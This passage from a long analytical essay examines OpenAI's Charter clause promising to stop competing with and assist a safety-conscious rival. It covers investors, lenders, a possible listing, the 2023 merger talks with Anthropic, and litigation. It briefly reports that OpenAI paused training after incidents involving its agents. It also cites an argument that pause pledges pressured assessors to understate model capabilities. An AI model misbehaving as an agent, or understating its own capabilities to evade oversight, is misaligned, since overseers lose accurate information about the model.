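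OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. If OpenAI's sales fell, Microsoft would receive less even though OpenAI hadn't missed a payment. Microsoft could object only if the contract obliges OpenAI to keep trying to sell its products, and the published terms don't include such a duty.

Amodei recalled finding a veto over mergers in Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI. If Microsoft had one, OpenAI would have needed its largest investor's permission to merge with a qualifying rival, less than two years after publishing the Charter. But the evidence is one participant's recollection, not a published contract, and the two companies have renegotiated several times since. The April 2026 terms that Willison quotes don't include a veto, but they are a summary, so it could have survived in an unpublished part of the contract.

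Microsoft may be able to block the promise without a veto. It had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, an opinion article in The Nation about that crisis, argues that Microsoft gained influence through its control of computing infrastructure and through contracts that kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft has less of this leverage now that its licence isn't exclusive and OpenAI has other suppliers, but it is still one of the largest.

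### Could OpenAI still pay its bills?

When it restructured, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft's cloud business, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That is nearly seven times the $36 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026. OpenAI also has a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. Contracts like these let suppliers afford to build data centres, and a supplier that has built one will want to be paid whether or not the customer is training models. OpenAI has not published the terms on which it could cancel.

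Stopping would therefore save less money than it seems to. SmartAsset cites an OpenAI projection that the company will spend almost $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, or about $56 billion a year. At that rate the money it raised in March would last a little over two years, so it will have to keep going back to investors. They can resist the clause without suing or voting, by declining to fund a company that has said it will stop competing.

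If OpenAI had paid for computers it no longer needed, the obvious step would be to let the rival have them. The rival would probably want them, since AI companies already buy computing capacity from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms that run into 2029, or roughly $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

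If OpenAI rented its spare capacity to Lab A at a similar price, its investors would have little to complain about, since the rent would cover some of OpenAI's costs. OpenAI might need its suppliers' consent, because cloud contracts often restrict reselling. But this would be an ordinary sale that OpenAI could make without a Charter. The clause makes a difference only if OpenAI charges less than the market price or gives Lab A capacity that OpenAI would rather use itself.

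A merged company would take on both companies' computing commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. Adding what OpenAI owes Microsoft and Cerebras brings the total to more than $1 trillion. The merged company would need to keep selling AI very quickly to pay these bills, which would make it harder to slow down as intended.

Lenders have more power than shareholders when money runs short. MPower's trouble began when it couldn't keep at least $17 million in cash, as its loans required. The lenders used their position to obtain most of the company, the right to appoint seven directors, and a veto over mergers, new borrowing and the hiring of managers. They did this without winning a shareholder vote or a lawsuit.

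OpenAI is better protected against losing its board in this way, because it generally needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that vote on directors. But loans commonly let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower sells major assets or changes hands, and the terms of OpenAI's loans aren't public. A decision to stop competing could lead lenders to demand repayment while OpenAI was losing customers.

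Creditors can also undo gifts. If a company transfers property for less than it is worth while insolvent, or becomes insolvent because of the transfer, its creditors can often recover the property or its value. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat them. Federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often cover older ones. So if OpenAI gave Lab A $20 billion to work on safety and went bankrupt 18 months later, Lab A might have to pay the money back, even if it had already spent it.

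Creditors never agreed to put the Charter ahead of their own claims, and a court wouldn't require them to. OpenAI would need to show that it could still pay its debts after helping the rival project, which would be far easier if it kept selling its existing products.

### What would a stock market listing change?

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It hadn't decided on timing, and said it might stay private for longer because some strategic moves are easier for a private company. Giving up its own AGI effort to help a competitor would be one such move. According to SmartAsset, Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027.

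If OpenAI listed its shares, far more shareholders could sue. For a listed company, section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $852 billion, the minimum stake would fall from $17 billion to $2 million. The safe harbour would still protect the directors, but they would have to defend many more cases.

Shareholders could also sue under federal securities law, where the balancing duty and its safe harbour are irrelevant. The share price would probably fall sharply when OpenAI announced that it was stopping, and people who had bought shares in the months before would claim that OpenAI had misled them about how likely it was to stop. In the handover scenario described earlier, both boards kept their finding secret from January until an agreement in June. A listed company can often keep negotiations secret, but it can't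 make misleading statements about its plans, and its insiders can't trade on what they know. It would usually have to disclose a major agreement within four business days of signing it.

If OpenAI were listed on a stock exchange, the promise would be easier to keep in one respect. Shareholders in a listed company usually can't demand a cash payment set by a court if they receive listed shares in the merger, so OpenAI and a listed partner would avoid that very large expense.

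The Foundation's power might not survive in its present form. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that after it goes public, the Foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors, and the Safety and Security Committee would keep its contractual rights. Nobody can take away the Foundation's special class of shares without its approval. But bankers may tell the Foundation that investors would pay more for a company with ordinary governance, and its directors would then have to decide whether control or more money would better serve the mission.

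While OpenAI's S-1 is confidential, the public can't check whether the company has told prospective shareholders about the clause. Anthropic's filing gives some idea of how OpenAI might handle the subject. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages is about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company won't slow down by itself.

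OpenAI will have to decide whether to mention the clause in its filing. If it warned investors that it might one day stop competing and help a rival, they would find it harder to claim later that they had been deceived. But the warning could lower the share price, and it would show that OpenAI still considered the promise to be in effect. If OpenAI left the clause out because it thought it had no realistic chance of using it, an attorney general might ask how that was consistent with its statement that the Charter describes the principles it will use. The public should be able to see what OpenAI decided before any shares go on sale, because American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

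The rival's shareholders could also challenge the deal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and once its shares trade on an exchange, investors need only $2 million in stock to bring a balancing claim. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to competitors if this plan fails. Agreeing to accept OpenAI's chips and spend the time gained on safety tests would delay that plan. Anthropic's directors should still find the decision easier to defend than OpenAI's directors would, because they would have the same safe harbour and would be receiving help instead of giving it.

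### Investors were warned, but does the warning still count?

OpenAI's simplest reply to an angry investor used to be that it had warned them. Its old operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit, and the same rule appeared on the cover of the 2023 agreement for Aestas, the employees' affiliate. The Aestas agreement is the clearest known example of an investor document that mentions the Charter. That year the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and saying goodbye. In the passage Willison quotes, the investors wail, but they had agreed to the terms and "had no legal recourse".

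Levine was joking, but he was roughly right about the law as it applied to the company at the time. The owners of a limited liability company can agree to reduce or even remove their managers' duties to them. The old notice therefore warned investors that they might lose money and also described a contract that would have left them little to sue over.

The contract no longer governs the business. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was replacing its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". It said the old structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Investors who exchanged their old interests for stock gained the rights of ordinary shareholders, subject to the mission-only rule and the Foundation's special powers. A corporation can waive its directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders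 less freely than the old company could.

So the warning no longer works as a waiver, though OpenAI could still use it as evidence. Someone who invested in 2023 can't claim to be surprised that OpenAI takes its Charter seriously. A judge deciding whether any sensible person would have approved the decision might also consider that OpenAI had publicly promised it since 2018.

This evidence is weakest against the newest shareholders. Those who invested $122 billion in March 2026 bought into a public benefit corporation, five months after the old agreement stopped mattering. They could have read the Charter on OpenAI's website and the mission-only rule in the company's certificate. But in the investor documents it has made public since the restructuring, OpenAI does not tell them that the Charter comes before their returns.

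## Why has the clause never been used?

For most of the time since 2018, OpenAI probably didn't use the clause because no rival was close enough to AGI. That explains why OpenAI kept competing, but not why there is so little sign that anyone there checked whether it should stop. The most useful evidence comes from a weekend in November 2023, when OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic, and from how both companies handled burdensome safety commitments in 2026.

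OpenAI is not known to have said publicly that it has applied the clause, considered applying it to a particular rival, or ruled that out. Its silence proves little, because a company that had privately considered a rival and decided against applying the clause would have had little reason to announce it. Several former directors have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and no discussion of whether a rival qualified is known to have come up. That is slightly stronger evidence that no such discussion took place, but the lawyers may not have asked about it.

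### A weekend of merger talks

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The reasons Toner and McCauley later gave did not concern a rival's progress. Toner said that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

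The board now needed a chief executive, and by Monday the press had learned that it had approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The board's proposal to merge with Anthropic was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, according to a person with direct knowledge cited in Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. He also declined the merger, according to two people briefed on the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the idea "didn't get very far".

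Sutskever gave a fuller account in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said the proposal came up on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", he said. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive.

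Toner disputed this at once. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as saying that she did not make the call happen and that the other directors did not support a merger.

| Question | News reports, November 2023 | Sutskever, October 2025 | Toner, after his deposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made contact? | OpenAI's board | Toner or Anthropic, he didn't know which | Not her |
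| Did the other directors support a merger? | Not reported | Yes, Toner most of all | No |
| How did Anthropic respond? | Amodei declined | With excitement, then practical objections | Not addressed |

Some of these conflicts may be smaller than they look. Anthropic's leaders could have been excited on Saturday and, after thinking about the practicalities, declined by Sunday. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a short repost of a Verge article, quotes Toner's later testimony that she thought making Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". She may have been willing to consider the idea without supporting it, and Sutskever, who disliked it, may have mistaken that willingness for support.

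Neither Toner nor Sutskever is a neutral witness. Toner was defending her own conduct, and Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But they agree that the call took place, and nobody has claimed the talks lasted long.

The least clear point is why the talks ended. Sutskever remembered Anthropic raising practical obstacles, but he didn't know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggests the two companies' agreements with their investors got in the way, which is plausible but only a guess.

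### Was the board trying to use the clause?

Probably not. There is no known account of anyone on the call mentioning the clause or claiming that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

The board's next moves also look like a search for a chief executive. After Amodei refused, the directors tried Nat Friedman, formerly of the software company GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. They settled on Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. None of these men was leading a project close to AGI, so none could have replaced Anthropic if the board had been trying to help a qualifying rival.

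The closest anyone is known to have come to the Charter's reasoning was in an argument between OpenAI's board and its executives. The executives said that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

Toner's remark follows from the Charter, though it sounds perverse coming from a director, because the stop-and-assist clause makes sense only if the company matters less than the outcome. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

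The episode is still the only known time OpenAI's directors discussed combining the company with a rival. They had more legal power than directors have had since the restructuring, but no agreed terms and very little time.

The board also faced a staff revolt. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of press coverage of the trial, reports that the entire executive team was threatening to resign. The board had expected Mira Murati, the head of technology, to steady the company, but she became unwilling to serve as interim chief executive. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and Toner and McCauley resigned.

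When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had opposed the merger, he replied that he just didn't want it. He did not say that Anthropic was careless or too far from AGI. Loyalty to one's own lab is natural, and directors would have to overcome it to vote to carry out the promise.

### Was any rival close enough, or good enough?

Until recently, forecasters put AGI more than two years away, as would be expected if the condition had never been met. As late as August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than most, put a milestone short of AGI just over two years away. In November, his group's forecast for something close to AGI probably moved to within two years.

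Altman sounded more confident. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that somebody would probably develop it "during this president's term". But a presidential term lasts four years, so he could have been right even if AGI was more than two years away. He also wasn't predicting that a rival would get there before OpenAI.

This explanation works well for 2018 until November 2026, although one blogger had argued in March that a rival already qualified. It has looked weaker since November, and it doesn't account for the apparent lack of preparation. A hospital that has never had a power cut can still show records of its generator tests. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, although campaigners have asked it twice about its preparations.

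OpenAI's leaders may instead have believed that no rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. That view would have been easy to hold in 2018, because the founders expected Google's DeepMind to lead and feared what it might do.

It is much harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders concluded Anthropic didn't qualify. The directors considered letting Anthropic's chief executive run OpenAI, which they would hardly have done if they thought Anthropic was reckless. A month before the firing, Toner had co-published a paper that, according to Fortune, portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. OpenAI has since let Anthropic test its models and held safety talks with it. If OpenAI's leaders had decided that Anthropic didn't qualify, they should have said somewhere what was wrong with it, but no such document or remark is known.

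Sutskever gave a more general reason for doubt in his deposition. He expected that, with very few exceptions, whoever ran AGI would be skilled at gaining and using power, so choosing among them would be much like choosing among politicians. Someone who believes this will see little point in giving up a company to put another such person in charge. But Sutskever had left OpenAI by then, and there is no evidence that its current leaders agree with him.

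### Whose job was it to ask?

Perhaps nobody had the job of deciding whether a rival qualifies, so nobody ever decided. If so, OpenAI would have no official, committee or regular report devoted to the question, and none is publicly known.

The Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has the job of reviewing OpenAI's own models. Not For Private Gain highlighted Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays. This shows that directors will sometimes hold up the business when the decision is clearly theirs.

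The AGI Readiness Team might have been a natural group to consider the clause. It studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly about a small number of companies gaining too much power. According to The Mendocino Voice, former member Rosie Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve the team. There is no evidence that the team ever considered the clause, but its closure left fewer people whose jobs might have led them to do so.

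OpenAI's directors in 2023 also struggled to establish what was happening in their own company, so they could not have worked out how close a secretive rival was to AGI. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had real doubts about what Altman was telling them. Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, but he took most of its screenshots from Murati and didn't check her claims with several of the people they concerned. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

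Raising the question could also be risky. Toner says that after her paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had once supported her removal.

At the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and then about Holden Karnofsky, who is linked to that organisation and is married to Daniela Amodei. Any director who proposed giving OpenAI's resources to Anthropic should expect similar questions. Some would be fair, since a director's ties to the company that would benefit are relevant. But the people who know a rival well enough to judge it best will often have such ties.

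This explanation fits OpenAI's silence best. It is also hard to disprove, because a company that considered the question in secret would look much the same from outside.

### Did the stakes become too large?

Money can't explain why OpenAI didn't use the clause in the first year, when it was a small nonprofit with no shareholders. If money mattered later, we would expect OpenAI to have softened the promise as investment grew and to have backed away from other burdensome commitments.

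There are signs of both. OpenAI restated the promise more weakly in 2019 and again in 2023, and later removed the cap on investors' returns. It may also have underfunded a different safety promise. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control, but sources close to the team put the real share at 1–2%, according to gentic.news' *New Yorker Exposes OpenAI's 'Merge & Assist' Clause, Internal Safety Conflicts* (2026). The article is a machine-written summary of the New Yorker's investigation and wrongly calls the published clause secret, so its figures need some caution.

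The same summary says that in November 2023 the directors had to choose between reversing their decision and watching the company fall apart. Microsoft's investment, an $86 billion deal involving the investor Thrive Capital, and employees' chance to sell their shares were all at risk. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but employees and investors together had enough leverage to undo the board's most important decision in less than a week. That decision replaced only one executive, and stopping frontier research would have threatened far more of the employees' and investors' money.

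Still, personal greed is too simple an explanation. Sutskever opposed the merger and later supported Altman's return, but he testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares that weekend. People may also sincerely believe that a mission needs money.

At the 2026 trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked an expert on nonprofits whether a lack of funds kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. The lawyer meant to show how well the nonprofit had done. The question also suggests that the Foundation could afford to lose some of its wealth for the sake of the mission. But most of its roughly $200 billion is a stake in the company that would have to stop competing, so using the clause could put most of that wealth at risk.

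The money at stake probably gave everyone a reason not to bring the clause up. There is no sign that OpenAI got as far as weighing it against its investors' interests and choosing the investors.

### A preference for many laboratories, or fear of the law?

OpenAI's leaders might have come to think that a field of competing laboratories is safer than one dominant project. Some of their statements point this way, such as OpenAI's reference in May 2025 to "a world of many great AGI companies".

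Altman's principles of April 2026 leave the clause out. The Machine Herald (2026), in a machine-written summary of a Euronews report, says he warned of a future in which a handful of companies held power. His alternative was power "held in a decentralized way by people". That is weaker support than it seems, because people could have wide access to AI built by two companies, or little access to AI built by ten.

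OpenAI has left the clause on its website, though a company that had changed its mind about concentrating AGI development would normally withdraw a promise to help concentrate it. Its leaders may have lost interest in the clause without ever deciding it was wrong.

In its June 2026 policy agenda, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that "democratic governments" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Someone who holds that view could reasonably be uneasy about two companies privately agreeing which of them should build AGI. But OpenAI published the agenda eight years after the Charter, so the agenda can help explain only recent inaction.

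Competition law is a real obstacle to carrying out the promise. If it had deterred OpenAI, the company would probably have sought permission to act on the clause or complained that it couldn't keep its word. There is no public sign that it did either.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers suing the laboratories cite in their complaint Amodei's call for a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. That gives OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to discourage any new public statement about stopping for a rival. But the suit can't explain the silence before September 2026, and competition law doesn't stop OpenAI's directors from asking among themselves whether a rival has met the condition. Nobody has identified the obstacles in the 2023 talks, though they may have been legal.

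### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic publicly dropped a comparable promise in February 2026. Its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, had committed it to pausing development if it couldn't make them safe. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic said it would still honour the original terms if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

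Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company had made its commitments unilaterally, hoping they would lead to legislation or an international treaty, and that neither had happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training while others continued, it would lose credibility when it talked about risks. The company also reasoned that withholding its models would do little for safety if competitors were releasing dangerous ones.

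Karnofsky, who helped devise the policy, defended the change for a different reason. He wrote that the old commitments did little for safety and created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Assessors have a reason to understate a danger if reporting it would stop work.

This applies at least as strongly to OpenAI's clause, because an OpenAI executive who underestimated a rival would be much harder to correct than an Anthropic employee who understated a model's abilities. The employee would be working from test results that colleagues could check, while the executive would be guessing about work that almost nobody at OpenAI could see.

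Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that Anthropic's logic made sense on its own terms, but thought it was more accurate to say the company "will not" make some commitments alone than that it "cannot". He concluded that voluntary commitments won't work. That conclusion goes a little too far on the evidence of one policy. Anthropic's pledge seems to have affected how its staff did their jobs, since they felt pressure from it.

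The comparison suggests why OpenAI has never had to withdraw the clause. Anthropic's staff had to apply their policy to each new model, so the company eventually had to keep the promise, break it or change it. OpenAI doesn't have to apply the clause routinely, so it can leave it in place without consequence.

The two companies' remaining promises might work together. Anthropic says it will hold back if it is well ahead, and OpenAI says it will stop if a rival gets there first. If Anthropic were leading and OpenAI dropped out, Anthropic might be far enough ahead of the next competitor for its own promise to apply. Neither company is known to have proposed this, and the arrangement would fail if Google were close behind.

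Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has argued for slowing down together. In June 2026 it said the world would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause, and that it would help build the systems needed to make one credible. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes.

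### What do OpenAI's pauses show?

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with its agents, OpenAI chose on its own to pause training of its most advanced models. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited the pause as evidence that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Altman and Brockman later said that it had damaged OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI's leaders will therefore sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, and its investors cannot always prevent one.

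However, these pauses set OpenAI back much less than the clause would, because it was able to resume and had released a new model by November. OpenAI was also responding to its own agents' behaviour, which its engineers could examine directly. To apply the clause, its directors would have to act on a forecast about another company, and the loss might be permanent.

A pause can also bring benefits that partly make up for what a laboratory loses. Experts told the Associated Press that laboratories could gain public favour and a chance to shape their own oversight by sounding the alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might appeal to investors worried about accidents. Those investors would be less pleased if OpenAI stopped competing.

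OpenAI may have discussed going further. According to the same Associated Press article, OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. In Bloomberg's account, relayed by Asianet Newsable, the talks seemed to be only about safety, though reporters may have been hearing about different conversations. Even if all three companies paused, OpenAI would be free to resume alongside its rivals, in roughly the same competitive position.

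## How have litigants and petitioners used the clause?

OpenAI has never acted on the stop-and-assist clause, but critics of its restructuring have cited the clause as evidence of OpenAI's purpose. They argue that if OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, its purpose can't have been to win the race to AGI or to make money. Campaigners put this argument to two attorneys general in April 2025. Musk's lawsuit centred on a different promise, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and a jury found that he had sued too late.

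### What the clause is supposed to prove

Not for Private Gain (2025) made the argument in an open letter asking Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring OpenAI had announced in December 2024. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees.

The campaigners began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the nonprofit's founding legal document, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They argued that building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose but could sometimes get in the way, and cited the clause as OpenAI's own example. If a race late in AGI's development left no time for safety, OpenAI would serve its mission by dropping out. They concluded that the purpose can't be to build AGI first, and that it can't be profit either, because OpenAI would be giving up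 its own business to help someone else's.

They also quoted OpenAI's leaders. Brockman said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". Altman said in 2018 that OpenAI had published its Charter so that the public would hold it accountable. In 2023 he named the ability to stop competing and assist another organisation as a benefit of the nonprofit's control. That remark is the most awkward for OpenAI, because the December 2024 plan would have ended that control.

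A judge might reach the same conclusion without the clause, or might have to ignore it. According to the campaigners' summary of the case law, Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of an organisation's articles and consider other evidence only if the articles are ambiguous. California courts are readier to consider such evidence if it supports a meaning that the words could reasonably have. In Delaware, the clause would matter only if a judge found the articles unclear on whether OpenAI had to build AGI itself. The clause is strong evidence that it did not, since OpenAI wrote it for a situation in which somebody else builds AGI.

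The argument is weaker as an objection to the restructuring. OpenAI's main public reason for the plan was that investors and skilled staff wanted ordinary shares, which its competitors could offer. The campaigners replied that a competitive advantage might be relevant but wasn't a sufficient reason to remove the nonprofit's control. But until a qualifying project gets close to AGI, the Charter requires OpenAI to stay "on the cutting edge", which costs a great deal. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and assist only a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, so it could accept everything the campaigners say about its purpose and still claim that it needs investors' money to stay ahead of careless rivals.

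The campaigners anticipated this reply and argued that it works only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. They gave reasons to doubt that, including reports that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. In their view, OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in having a nonprofit's duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. This is a good answer, but it depends more on OpenAI's record and legal structure than on the clause.

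### Two questions for OpenAI

The campaigners also wanted to keep the clause for its own sake. They listed it among six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk, and one of their demands was that it be kept. They warned that even if the new company said it would honour the clause, it could easily abandon it later for reasons unrelated to the mission.

They wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether the new company would recommit to the clause, and whether OpenAI believed that other frontier developers were not "mission aligned". Either answer to the second question would cause OpenAI trouble. If it said no rival was aligned, it would have to explain what was wrong with each. If it said one was, a victory for that rival could be a success for OpenAI's mission, and the need to beat it would be a poor reason to restructure. OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly.

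The campaigners made their most ambitious use of the clause in response to OpenAI's argument about China. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI had argued that American AI must stay ahead of AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. The campaigners replied that other American developers were also at the frontier. If the aim was for an American company to reach AGI first, OpenAI could give its computing capacity, staff and technology to one of them, or to the government. They cited the clause as a precedent for helping instead of competing.

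But this stretches the clause a long way. The campaigners called it only "a related scenario". OpenAI wrote the clause to leave time for safety, and helping an American company outrun a Chinese one could leave less time for it. The clause shows that OpenAI once thought helping another developer could be the best way to serve its mission, but not that this would be the best way to beat China.

### OpenAI's reply to California

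OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May, answers a separate petition that nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had sent on 9 April. Those petitioners said OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. They wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and distribute them to independent charities.

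The lawyers replied that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stakes in the business, which nobody had diverted, and that it had received fair value for the assets it transferred to the business in 2019. They added that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, as OpenAI had announced ten days earlier. They cited the Charter several times but never mentioned the clause.

| Part of the Charter | How Not for Private Gain used it, April 2025 | How OpenAI used it, May 2025 |
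|---|---|---|
| The mission | To show that AGI must benefit humanity, whoever builds it | To show that OpenAI's purpose hasn't changed |
| Being on the cutting edge | To show that building AGI is a means to the mission | To show why OpenAI needs to keep up with competitors |
| The duty to humanity | To show that the mission comes before investors | Not cited |
| The stop-and-assist clause | To show that racing can harm the mission, and as a safeguard to keep | Not cited |

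The omission isn't very suspicious on its own, because the lawyers were answering a petition about assets. But their letter relies heavily on OpenAI's need to compete. They said that GPT-3 had required more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. They also said that, more recently, many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and that those who invested had made their money conditional on changing it. They warned that if OpenAI couldn't raise more capital, AGI might end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission.

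This is good evidence that OpenAI needed more money to stay at the frontier, but it doesn't show that humanity needed OpenAI there, which is the premise the clause qualifies. The lawyers quoted the part of the Charter that supports competing and left out the exception, while the campaigners had quoted both.

The lawyers also misstated the mission slightly. They first quoted the Charter correctly, saying that the mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. A few pages later they said that the mission of both the nonprofit and the new company was "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". This may have been loose drafting, but it blurs the distinction the lawyers were using the clause to make, and the campaigners have since complained about the same shift.

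The letter may also be a clue to how OpenAI would judge its rivals. The lawyers named Meta, Google and Musk's xAI as competitors. They noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation but said it had no charitable mission. If a rival needed a charitable mission to be "value-aligned", Anthropic, another public benefit corporation, would probably not qualify either, and the clause might never apply to a leading developer. But the lawyers didn't mention Anthropic, and OpenAI has not said that it reads the clause this way.

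### What did Musk sue over?

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, after dropping an earlier one in state court. By November it contained 26 claims. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that his amended complaint of May 2025 still alleged that OpenAI had tricked him into giving nearly $45 million by falsely promising to remain a nonprofit. News reports of the trial put his contributions at $38 million.

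That month Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the case and let seven counts go ahead on an expedited schedule, according to MLex (2025). Just before the trial, she reduced it to two claims at Musk's request, Fortune (2026) reported. One was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit. Musk wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, a court order restoring OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organisation, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

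The clause is weak evidence that OpenAI promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit. A company with shareholders can also promise to help a rival, and OpenAI repeated a version of the promise in 2019, in the same post that announced its capped-profit company. The clause is good evidence, though, that OpenAI's purpose wasn't to win the race to AGI.

Musk also can't have relied on the Charter when he made his first gifts. OpenAI published it in April 2018, and according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he gave money between 2016 and 2020. He could say that he relied on it for later gifts, since Altman had sent him the draft, but he would then have to explain why a promise to help a rival led him to expect that OpenAI would never take investors' money.

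Musk also owns a competing laboratory, xAI. At the trial he said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. If he told a court that OpenAI's purpose required it to give way to a rival, people would obviously ask whether he meant xAI.

For anyone interested in the clause, the lawsuit has been most useful for the documents and testimony it made public, including Sutskever's account of the merger talks with Anthropic and emails from the months when OpenAI was drafting the Charter.

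### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief supporting Musk. Such briefs let people who aren't parties to a case offer the court information or arguments.

In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees to defend the creation of the for-profit business in 2019. The former employees had described the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiaries as "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from its mission.

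The quotation supports the lawyers on that point, since even critics on Musk's side had accepted that a nonprofit could properly run such a business. But the former employees were praising the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI had dropped its plan to give up that control only ten days before the lawyers wrote. The quotation is therefore at least as useful against the December 2024 plan as in defence of the 2019 one.

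### OpenAI's defence in court

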